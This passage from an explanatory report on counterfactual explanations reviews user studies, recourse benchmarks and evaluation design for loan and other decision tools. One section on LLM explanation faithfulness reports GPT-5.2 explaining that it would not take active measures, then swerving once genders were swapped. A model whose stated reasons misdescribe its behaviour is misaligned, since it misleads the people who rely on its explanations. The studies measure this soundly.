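Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend several safeguards. Fixed rules can catch harmful suggestions, such as advising an overweight young patient to exercise less. A language model can also check whether advice is practical, which could catch a counterfactual suggestion that an 80-year-old with a heart condition take up intensive running. However, advice that sounds practical may not change the risk model's prediction as promised.

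The software has to run the model again to check that. Wang and colleagues recommend this for models so complex that their search has to use a simpler approximation. The program tests each plan on the original model. If a plan fails, the program rules it out and searches for another. A chatbot could do the same by converting its final advice back into input values and running the risk model on them. It could then show the values and the new prediction next to the advice, and label anything it could not convert as unchecked.

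Even then, a lower predicted risk does not prove that the patient's heart will benefit.

### An experiment that gave everyone the same information

People who use an interactive explanation often see information that people with a static one do not. If they understand the model better, the reason could be either having control or seeing the extra information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

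Sixty-four students of technical subjects had 30 minutes in a laboratory to work out how a model made its decisions. Each case had five inputs, labelled A to E, and an outcome, F. Only A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other. Participants could choose from ten cases and press a button to see ten counterfactuals for a case, as often as they liked.

The three groups differed in who controlled the search. In the fixed group, every input always had the same weight and nobody could exclude any. In the randomised group, the computer picked new weights each time and had a 15 percent chance of excluding each input. In the user-controlled group, participants set the weights with sliders and chose which inputs to exclude.

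Afterwards, participants said which inputs affected the outcome, predicted the model's decisions on new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse a decision. Kölmel and colleagues combined the answers into a score out of 10.

| Average | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
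| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Cases selected plus sets of counterfactuals generated | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Seconds per case | 64.7 | 114.1 | 51.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with sliders explored almost twice as much as the fixed group, but neither understanding of the model nor satisfaction differed significantly between the three groups. Kölmel and colleagues had expected the randomised group to understand the model best. People with sliders found the task more mentally demanding than the fixed group did, and more frustrating than either of the other groups did.

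With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 95 percent interval for the effect of user control runs from about 1.2 points worse than the fixed version to 0.6 points better, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

Participants in the user-controlled group excluded inputs about a third of the time. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to simplify the task, since people had to learn the sliders while also trying to understand the model. Those in the randomised group spent the longest on each case, perhaps because they were looking for a reason behind the random settings.

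The fixed group rated their understanding of the model highest, and significantly higher than the user-controlled group did. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their understanding when they see less of a system's complexity. But the user-controlled group may equally have underestimated theirs, since all three groups scored about the same. Either way, asking users whether they understand a model is a poor way to choose between interfaces.

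### Why some earlier interfaces helped more

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found a clear benefit from interaction. They asked 199 people to learn how a model made university admissions decisions based on 15 attributes. Some could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. The researchers estimated that the interactive versions led to about two more correct answers out of 12 but took 4.75 minutes longer.

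Compared with a control group that saw only a list of the attributes, people who could see how the model added up its score gave 2.9 more correct answers with the interactive version and 1.3 more with the static one. For people who could not see this, the gains were 2.3 and 0.6. With the rest of the interface the same, interaction therefore added between 1.5 and 1.8 correct answers, slightly less than the headline figure.

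The static group also had worse evidence to learn from. If one applicant has better grades, higher test scores and stronger references than another, comparing the two decisions does not show which of these mattered. Someone with the interactive version could raise only the grades and see the effect. Cheng and colleagues then tested participants on this kind of change, which the interactive group had been able to practise.

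This would explain why the benefit disappeared when Kölmel and colleagues gave every group access to counterfactuals for the same cases. Their review also includes a loan scenario in which people understood a model better after seeing several counterfactuals instead of one, so extra information can help on its own.

But more information does not always help. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tested explanations of car insurance prices on 80 people. One version let users sort the explanations and see what the price would be with other values, such as a different car. People were more satisfied when they could explore, but their understanding did not significantly improve. When the interface had no other additions, participants averaged 14.3 correct answers out of 22 with exploration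 and 14.4 without it.

The questions may explain the difference. Bove and colleagues mostly asked whether a factor affected the customer's price and in which direction, which the basic version already showed, so prices for other cars added little. Information seems to help when people could not answer the question without it, and an interactive interface is one way to provide it.

Control itself could still matter for more complicated models. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that their task was abstract and had few inputs, and the fixed group already scored well. With 15 or more inputs, choosing which ones to investigate may be important. A study could test this by showing a static group recordings of the changes that interactive users made, so that both groups see the same evidence.

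Their participants also had no use for a personal plan, because nobody has a reason to prefer changing input A to changing input B. Eve had good reasons to prefer a mortgage to a smaller loan. Controls may help people like her find advice they can follow, even if they don't learn more about the model.

### Defaults, limits and warnings

Since controls take effort to use, an interface for applicants should start with a few finished plans and let people adjust them. GAM Coach does this and hides the details of each input until the user clicks on it. Its plans can change up to four inputs by default. Two would probably be a better default, because the plans people chose changed 2.1 inputs on average, and all 12 people who altered the limit lowered it to one or two.

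Wang and colleagues suggest predicting a new user's preferences from those of earlier users. This could save time, but many of the predictions would be wrong because people disagreed so much about the loan amount. Wrongly predicting that a change is impossible for a user would be especially harmful, because it would hide plans the user might have liked. Kölmel and colleagues recommend short explanations of what users can learn from each control. For example, a label could tell users to exclude savings if they want to know whether a higher income would be enough.

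The interface should also prevent impossible combinations. Some are impossible by definition. For example, someone who owes $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit uses 30 percent of her credit. If she changes the limit to $15,000, the program should automatically change the percentage to 20. Other combinations contradict common sense, such as being 25 years old and having worked for 20 years.

The interface should warn users when they enter a combination of values that is possible but rare, because a model's predictions are less reliable for inputs unlike its training data. GAM Coach shows how common each value is, but not how common each combination is. The interface could count similar past applicants and warn the user if there are only a few. It should still accept the input, because the user may really be in that position, but it could recommend asking the bank to review the case.

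Users also need to see whether they are changing an input or planning an action. Bove and colleagues put a note next to their alternative prices explaining that a car's value depends on its make and model, so changing only one of these "does not accurately reflect reality". The note is accurate, but users may overlook it, and they still have to work out the realistic price themselves.

A clearer design would have two separate modes. Take the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 (in thousands of dollars), who needs a score of zero. In a mode called "change the form", she raises her income by 12.5 and her savings stay at 10. Her score is

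0.05 × 52.5 + 0.10 × 10 − 4 = −0.375,

and the model rejects her. In a mode called "plan a change", the program assumes that she also saves 30 percent of the raise, and the model approves her.

The second mode should display the 30 percent, let her change it, and ask when she expects to reapply. If she then downloads a receipt like Eve's, the receipt should state whether the bank promises to approve her if she gets the raise, or only if her savings also grow as planned.

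## Designing a test of whether the explanation works

A signed receipt can prove which plan a bank offered, but the bank must still test whether its advice tool helps people get loans. It could follow real applicants for a year, have volunteers do exercises for an hour, or have a computer score the advice in a few minutes. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into these three levels. The two quicker tests are useful to the bank only if they predict how well the tool will work for real applicants.

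### One loan tool at three levels

Take a tool that explains rejections under the earlier formula, with all amounts in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 4.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. The bank gives the tool to randomly chosen rejected applicants and counts how many later get a loan and repay it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shorter version of the task, such as having loan officers advise people from old files. They consider explanations written by humans an important baseline. Doing better than a bare rejection letter is a weak result if a ten-minute call from a loan officer helps applicants more than the tool does.

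In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified version of the real task. For example, volunteers who don't need a loan read explanations about invented applicants and answer questions. This is cheaper than a test with real applicants, and the bank can control conditions such as how long people have to read. But the volunteers don't have to act on the explanations, for example by saving money, so the experiment doesn't test whether real applicants would.

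In a functionally-grounded evaluation, a program calculates a proxy measure that stands in for a test with people, such as how much the advice would change each of 1,000 old applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. It may also suit methods that are not yet mature, or cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

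Most studies of counterfactual explanations have not tested them on users. A 2021 review, cited in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), found that only 21 percent of studies tested a specific method on users, and 7 percent compared methods with user tests.

Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open how results at one level predict results at another, including which proxies suit which applications and what a simplified task has to keep from the real one. They propose a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and a measured result in each cell. Patterns in the table could show which tasks resemble each other, so that a result for one would help predict a result for another. Filling the table would take a lot of work because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. They therefore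 suggest some likely similarities that could be tested with less work, such as how much time users have, how expert they are, and whether they want to understand one decision or the whole model. By those criteria, a loan officer with a queue of files and an applicant with a year to act have different tasks, even if both use the same tool.

### Two kinds of test question

In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what must change for the system to give a desired output. Suppose volunteers have read that the model rejected an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10, and would have approved her with an income of 60. The test could then include these two questions:

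- Forward simulation: "Another applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 12. Will the model approve the loan?" The score is 2.5 + 1.2 − 4 = −0.3, so the answer is no. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.
- Counterfactual simulation: "The first applicant cannot earn more. What is the smallest amount of savings that would get her the loan: 12, 15, 20 or 30?" The answer is 20, because 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

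The explanation gives neither answer, since it leaves out how much savings count. A volunteer might work this out from several explanations, but not from this one alone. But if the question is about someone with an income of 65 and savings of 10, the explanation almost states the answer. Whoever writes the test should record in advance which questions the explanation ought to help with. Otherwise a low score could mean either that people misunderstood the explanation or that it didn't contain the information they needed.

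Volunteers may also answer with what the bank ought to do instead of what its model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim count an answer as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) has a language model take the test, with instructions warning that the other model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer will not work. A bank could add questions in which its model does something odd, such as giving a customer credit for a late payment, as the earlier model did. People will get those questions right if they have understood the model, but not if they rely on common sense.

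Asking people which of two explanations is better, a method Doshi-Velez and Kim also list, is quicker but measures preference. In the driving experiment, many people ranked the most helpful combination last.

### Scoring advice without people

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual proxies over N rejected people, where xᵢ is person i's record, x′ᵢ is the record the advice would produce, and f is the model.

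- Validity is the share of people for whom f(x′ᵢ) is the decision they want.
- Distance is the average of ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The number of changes is the average count of features that differ between xᵢ and x′ᵢ.
- Plausibility is the average distance from x′ᵢ to the most similar real records (five of them in the benchmark). A lower figure is better.
- Future validity, a measure of robustness, is the share of successful advice that a later model would also accept.

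A plan that is valid in this sense can still fail in practice, because the program only edits the record.

The proxies can also give conflicting results for the same applicant. The table compares two ways for her to reach a score of zero. Its last row uses the formula from the earlier retraining example, 0.055 × income + 0.08 × savings − 4.

| | Earn 20 more | Earn 4 more and save 8 more |
|---|---|---|
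| Score now | 0 (approved) | 0 (approved) |
| Distance | 20 | 8.9 |
| Number of changes | 1 | 2 |
| Score after retraining | 0.1 (approved) | −0.14 (rejected) |

The combined plan is less than half as far away, but it needs more changes and stops working when the bank retrains its model. To choose between plans, someone has to decide how much each measure matters.

### What a benchmark of 27 methods found

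Ahmed and colleagues tested 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, with up to 50 rejected people per combination. They found no single best method. The table shows results for four of the methods on a neural network that predicts credit risk from 20 features.

| Method | Validity | Features changed | Distance | Plausibility (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
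| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

CFVAE, which learns to generate realistic records, always succeeds and produces the most plausible results, but its suggestions require people to change more than half of their features. Wachter's search produces results close to the original record but fails for three people in ten.

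Failing for some people can shorten a method's average distance, because the averages appear to cover only the people for whom the method succeeded. On data about reoffending, Wachter's search had a validity of 100 percent and an average distance of 0.16 with a linear model. With a neural network, its validity fell to 74 percent and its average distance to 0.07. The distance may have fallen because the search failed for the people who needed large changes. A fairer comparison would use only the people for whom every method found advice, and report the failures separately.

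Results for one model often did not carry over to another. On the reoffending data, CFVAE's validity fell from 100 percent with the linear model to 38 percent with the neural network, and the validity of a method called LARR fell from 100 percent to zero. On the credit data, CFVAE's validity was 100 percent with both models. Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether advice from seven methods designed for robustness would still work after a switch to a model trained on a second credit dataset. With neural networks, future validity ranged from 34 percent to 100 percent, the highest figure being for LARR, which had produced no working advice for the neural network on the reoffending data. A bank therefore has to run the comparison on its own model.

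Rankings may also depend on whose implementation is tested. Ahmed and colleagues checked their versions of the methods against published results. For CFVAE, all 32 comparable figures came within 15 percent of the originals, but for ROAR, another method designed for robustness, only 36 of 72 did. The team mostly kept the settings from the original publications, so tuning them could change the rankings. The benchmark does not yet support structural causal models, so its scores can't reflect whether a method accounts for relationships such as savings growing with income.

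### Whether people choose the nearest option

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that distance is only a proxy for what people can actually do. Choudhury and colleagues tested how good a proxy it is by asking people to choose between two ways of getting a loan. Someone who picks between two options at random will match any measure 50 percent of the time.

In a pilot study, 20 online workers each made 20 choices. They picked the option nearer by ordinary distance in 63.81 percent of cases and the one with fewer changes in 69.51 percent, both somewhat better than guessing. Choudhury and colleagues had selected pairs in which ordinary distance favoured one option and a weighted distance favoured the other, so these figures don't describe choices in general. The weights reflected the researchers' own view of how hard each change is, and people who chose the nearer option may have been rejecting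 those weights.

In the main study, forty-one people attended two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, each person made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated how hard that person found it to change each of five features. In the second, each person chose between an option that was nearer by ordinary distance and one that was easier according to those personal estimates. On average, they chose the easier option 80.2 percent of the time.

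That means they chose the nearer option only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in the pilot. The drop does not necessarily mean people changed their minds about distance, because the comparison also changed. The pilot compared distance with a set of weights that suited few people, while the main study compared it with weights fitted to each person. A figure for how often a proxy "agrees with people" means little unless the study also reports how the researchers chose the options.

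The interviewers also made people's preferred options gradually harder, and everyone eventually switched to the other option or refused both. One person would not pick a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers made no difference, since people chose $5,800 over $5,766.01 about half the time.

Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a model that first discards options beyond a person's limits and then picks the one with the lowest personal cost. It predicted 84.37 percent of choices, where chance was again 50 percent. That is 27 of only 32 choices, because both options were within the person's limits in just 32 of the 369 scenarios. If the choices were independent, the 95 percent interval is about 68 to 93 percent. The researchers also built the model from the same study's data and warn that it may fit those data too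 closely. The earlier 63.81 percent came from different people, pairs and selection rules, so the rise to 84.37 percent can't be read as a 20-point improvement. The 80.2 percent is better evidence for personal costs, because the weights came from one interview and the choices from another.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, asked participants for ratings instead of choices. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying for one. Participants submitted their own details, waited two weeks and received a rejection with five suggested plans. They then rated each plan from 1 to 7 on how reasonable it was as an explanation for the rejection and how willing they were to carry it out.

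Neither distance nor the number of changes was related to how reasonable people found a plan. People were most willing to act on plans with the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as plans became more demanding, and then levelled off. So distance may help tell an easy plan from a hard one, but it can't rank two hard ones.

Some people distrusted the smallest changes. One participant, told to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, commented, "Almost same". This participant had reason for doubt, because extra teleworking would not have changed the decision. Under the experiment's hidden rule, the lender rejected everyone because the loan was too large for their income, but Tominaga and colleagues had left income out of the plans so that they could study other features. The ratings may therefore show that people can spot an inadequate explanation, and people might have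 responded differently to a plan that would have worked. Participants also did not have to carry out a plan, so the study measured intentions rather than actions.

### Predicting a language model's next answer

A language model has no short list of features to edit, but people can still test whether its explanations help them predict its answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced such a test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model says that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about starfish is correct.

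The test also extends to longer texts, where nobody could predict the exact wording. An explanation can still narrow the possibilities, for example from all summaries of an article to those that mention the opening ceremony.

The original test measured readers' accuracy only when they had the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that this doesn't show how much the explanation helped, since readers might have guessed right without it. Some questions also required knowledge that the explanation didn't provide. In one example, a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

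Mayne and colleagues therefore compared predictions with and without explanations. They used 7,000 pairs of real cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two features, and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, made the predictions. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, they also calculated

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

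If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it achieves 6 of the 20 percentage points of improvement possible, a normalised gain of 30 percent. Explanations raised accuracy for every model by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent.

In roughly 6 to 15 percent of cases, however, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

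They also replaced each explanation with one a different model wrote for the same answer. These substitutes produced about nine tenths of the gain. A model's own explanation seems to contain something extra, but most of the benefit came from information another model could supply.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar pattern for three small models that answered questions about short passages. A language model again predicted their answers. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4. Naming the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, but naming single words added almost nothing. Having a language model turn the highlighted evidence into fluent prose added about 2 points. The reasoning of one model, Llama, improved predictions of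 its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18 on average, which means that much of the reasoning was useful information about the passage.

People gained far less in another experiment by the same researchers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 percent without explanations to 63.4 percent with them, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A study would need about 9,200 independent answers per condition to detect such a small gain reliably. The volunteers saw the explanations in a second phase, so practice could explain some of the extra confidence.

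Volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. A persuasive but irrelevant detail could mislead them. After reading that mail carriers have less dangerous jobs than some other workers, one volunteer assumed that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

Language models that took the same kind of test gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on which model made the predictions. On the questions that people also answered, the language model matched their predictions only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about half for unrelated guesses. A language model's predictions are therefore another proxy measure, and so far a poor substitute for people's.

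Tests on natural conversations are harder still. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for odd behaviour in a model's replies and find the causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

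Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into test questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. For questions with the answer "no", they used edits that the agent had thought promising but that had little effect. Another AI model then answered the questions, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely said that one caused the other. All three had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. The baseline was strong because the predictor could read the whole conversation. People with less time or skill might have gained more from the tools.

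### A test plan for the loan tool

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its tool helps more rejected applicants get a loan they can repay. It can first use proxies to discard advice that fails on its own model, then test the tool with volunteers to find misunderstandings. After that, it needs a trial that randomly assigns real applicants to four groups.

| Group | What applicants receive | What the comparison with the tool shows |
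|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The usual rejection letter | Whether the tool helps at all |
| Equal information | Records of approved applicants, including the one the tool would recommend | Whether the explanation adds anything to the facts in it |
| Human advice | A call from a loan officer | Whether the tool is as good as a person |
| Tool | The tool's explanation and advice | n/a |

The test needs a comparison group that receives equal information, because any explanation reveals something about the model. The laboratory experiment handled this by giving every group the same kind of counterfactuals. For a language model, an explanation written by another model can provide this comparison.

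Volunteers should answer questions about applicants who did not appear in the explanations they read. Some questions should involve changes that look important but have no effect, as in Karvonen's test. Otherwise, people who expect every change to matter will score well. The bank should also reserve some volunteers until it has finished adjusting the tool. If it adjusts the wording until one group understands it, that group's score will overstate how well other people would understand it.

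**Include facts the system doesn't know.** Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest collecting medical cases in which the system has the patient's record but lacks some facts that only the clinician can see. The bank could do the same for its loan officers. Suppose the form shows savings of 10, but a note from the interview records that 6 of this is a loan from the applicant's brother, due back next month. Once she repays it, her score will be 0.05 × 40 + 0.10 × 4 − 4 = −1.6, so she needs 1.6 more points, not 1. If officers who use the tool miss this more often than officers without it, the explanation is drawing their attention away from the note. People can predict a model perfectly and still make this mistake, so the bank has to test officers' decisions as well as their understanding.

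**Record actions as well as ratings.** The bank should ask applicants whether they understand the advice and intend to follow it, and then record who starts, who finishes, who reapplies, who gets a loan and who repays it. It should also ask what the attempt cost them. The results have to cover everyone in each group, including those who never came back. Imagine that 60 of 100 people reapply after the usual letter and 24 get a loan, while 30 of 100 reapply after using the tool and 18 get one. The approval rate among those who reapply has risen from 40 to 60 percent, but fewer people have a loan. (If the other six could not have repaid, that may be a good result, which is why the bank needs the repayment figures.)

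The bank needs about 350 people in each group of the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share of people who get a loan.

When the bank retrains the model, it should check its past advice against the new version and repeat the prediction test with people who learned the old model. For example, a loan officer may still believe that savings of 20 are enough for an applicant with an income of 40, although the new model rejects her. The bank could tell half the officers what changed and give the other half only the new explanations, to test whether a notice is enough to correct such beliefs.

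## What experiments show about people's decisions

Even a well-tested loan tool has little information about the rest of an applicant's life, such as when her lease ends or how many hours she can work. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) report three experiments on what people do when such facts conflict with the tool's advice.

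### Planning around an unknown timetable

Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications a hiring model had rejected. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses over the next three semesters, and each course added one star to one skill. The plan had to get the student accepted as quickly as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent.

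For each student, participants saw either a counterfactual, which showed a set of star ratings that the model would have accepted, or reason codes, which ranked the three skills that mattered most. Neither explanation took the course timetable into account. With some timetables, students could finish the recommended courses in two semesters. With the timetables that Upadhyay and colleagues call misaligned, the recommended courses took three semesters, although one other successful combination took only two.

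The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and the third replaced it with two counterfactuals. The analyses included 100, 100 and 102 people, each of whom used both types of explanation in their experiment. In each cell below, the figure for reason codes comes second, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Compared with reason codes | Plans accepted | Semesters, aligned timetable | Semesters, misaligned timetable |
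|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% v 77.2% | 2.00 v 2.08* | 2.90 v 2.47* |
| Bar chart | 81.0% v 79.2% | 2.09 v 2.06 | 2.62 v 2.52* |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% v 72.3%* | 2.00 v 2.01 | 2.95 v 2.36* |

Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about one successful plan in ten took two, compared with about half for an average of 2.47. The effect size was 0.61 for this delay and 0.75 for the delay with two counterfactuals. Researchers usually call effect sizes above 0.5 large.

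An example with two of the model's actual weights shows how a ranking can help. Suppose a student needs 2.1 more points, and each star is worth 0.8 points in statistics and 0.5 in algebra. In the counterfactual, the student takes three statistics courses, but the college offers the third only in the last semester. Two statistics courses and one algebra course would add the 2.1 points sooner. A counsellor who has seen algebra ranked second has a reason to try that combination, but one who has seen only the counterfactual doesn't know whether algebra counts for much.

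Participants' comments fit this account. Most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely, while those with reason codes wrote more about time. When both counterfactuals in the third experiment took three semesters, some people felt they had to follow one of them. When one took only two, most people chose it, and their plans were shorter than with reason codes (2.13 against 2.34 semesters).

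The semester averages cover only accepted plans, so they leave out quick plans that failed. With two counterfactuals, participants got more students accepted even when the timetable was misaligned. A student who can wait might prefer a slower plan with a lower risk of another rejection.

The reason codes were also more informative than a bank's would be. Participants could work out the order of all four skills from a ranking of three, and they knew that each course added exactly one star. A bank's code like "low account balance", picked from 30 features, is much less helpful. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people follow a single route too closely than that banks should go back to reason codes. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend more work on multiple counterfactuals and consider interactive tools like GAM Coach promising. With such a tool, a student could specify that she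 has only two semesters.

Reason codes led to faster plans, but in each experiment about three quarters of participants preferred the alternative, often because it was more specific.

### A range instead of a single value

A counterfactual can be specific and still give people a choice of values. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared single values with ranges. In one example, the single value is an income of $854 and the range is $412 to $1,013. The model was guaranteed to approve any application in which every feature fell within its range.

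The 252 participants imagined that a lender had rejected their loan applications. They answered 12 questions about which change would help, whether a new application would succeed, and which small change could undo an approval. People who saw ranges got 9.24 answers right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. The group that saw ranges also rated their own understanding higher (18.3 against 13.5 out of 25) and were more satisfied.

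The explanation's format mattered less. VanNostrand and colleagues presented the same content as a table, as sentences, or as points and bars on number lines, and found no significant difference in understanding. People took about six minutes to answer the questions with number lines and about eight with sentences.

Ranges had an advantage in this test because they contained more of the answers. The explanation stayed on the screen, so when a new application fell inside the ranges, participants could see that the model would approve it. Many participants who were shown single values instead assumed that an application close to the recommended one would succeed. That assumption was risky because the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can reject an application with a higher income than one it approves. A fairer comparison would have given the single-value group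 several approved applications from within the same ranges.

The extra information is useful in itself to an applicant, though. If her savings differ slightly from the plan, she can see from a range whether that matters.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested whether people also learn how a model behaves in new cases. In their experiment, 236 online workers estimated house prices with the help of an AI prediction. The researchers randomly assigned them to see counterfactuals with ranges, counterfactuals with single values, feature importance scores or no explanation. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at €50,000 less.

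People who saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than people who saw no explanation, while those who saw single values or importance scores did not. However, the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so this is weak evidence that ranges work better than single values.

In the next part, participants saw new houses and had to predict the AI's estimate before seeing it or any explanation. No group did significantly better than another. This is compatible with the large difference VanNostrand and colleagues found, because their participants could consult a relevant explanation while answering. Ranges seem to help people judge the case they are looking at, but there is little evidence that they teach people to predict the AI's output for new cases.

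Finally, participants chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate each price. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those without explanations. This may have been sensible, since the AI's errors tended to be smaller than people's own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not test whether people would stop relying on an inaccurate one. When they hid three of the house's ten features, the effect of seeing ranges disappeared, and every group chose the AI in most cases.

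### Learning from better and worse alternatives

People who use a system every day can learn from repeated feedback, whereas applicants may get only one or two more attempts. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) studied this kind of learning in *For Better or Worse*, using an online game in which players fed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a model then calculated how much the pack would grow or shrink. Under a rule hidden from players, adding leaves of one plant helped, up to five leaves, but only in combination with one or two leaves of another.

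After every second round, players saw their recent choices and results. One group also saw a similar diet that would have worked better, another saw one that would have worked worse, and a third saw one of each. The fourth group got no explanation. Kuhl and colleagues analysed the results of 158 players.

From round 4 onwards, players who saw only better diets had significantly larger packs than players who saw no explanations. Their packs were also larger than those of players who saw only worse diets from round 7, and larger than those of players who saw both from round 8. Players who saw only worse diets did no better than those who saw no explanations.

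Players can copy a better diet, while a worse one only rules out one of many possibilities. Large packs therefore do not prove that players understood the rule. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which plants mattered, players who had seen better diets averaged 6.6 correct answers out of 10, and those who had seen worse diets averaged 5.2. The group without explanations averaged 6.7, but this average left out "I do not know" answers, which were common in that group. This makes it unclear whether explanations taught players more about the plants than the game alone did.

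The game rewarded only growth, which suits feedback that describes a better outcome. Someone who already has a loan may want to know how far her savings can fall before the bank would refuse to renew it, which requires feedback that describes a worse outcome. Kuhl and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne that suggests this second kind of feedback can help. People's own decisions, such as whether they would be prepared to drive after drinking, agreed better with the system's after explanations that described a worse outcome. This result was incidental to what Celar and Byrne had set out to study.

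### Predicting a system and deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne used a task from Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022). In that paper, *Features of Explainability*, 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Warren and colleagues compared counterfactuals with causal explanations. For an app that judges whether someone is over the drink-drive limit, a causal explanation might be "you are over the limit because you had five drinks". The counterfactual would be "if you had had three drinks, you would have been under the limit".

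According to Upadhyay and colleagues' summary of this research, people predicted the system more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but not more accurately than with causal explanations. In Celar and Byrne's experiments, however, people made better decisions of their own with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. Testing only people's predictions could therefore have missed this benefit.

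Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categories more easily than explanations about quantities. This makes sense, because there is nothing between "empty stomach" and "full stomach", but if an explanation goes from five drinks to three, the reader still doesn't know the outcome for four. Giving a range fills this gap, but most methods for generating counterfactuals treat categories and quantities alike.

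### Deciding whether to follow AI advice

A loan officer or doctor deciding whether to accept a system's advice about someone else can over-rely on the system, by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it, by rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow the system reduces under-reliance but may increase over-reliance, so an experiment needs to include cases in which the system is wrong.

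Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, gave four loan applications to 179 people, mostly students, researchers or online workers. The AI was right about two and wrong about the other two. Participants decided before and after they saw an explanation, which was a counterfactual, an if-then rule or a list of important features. Half read that the AI was 96 percent accurate and half that it was 63 percent accurate, though everyone saw the same predictions.

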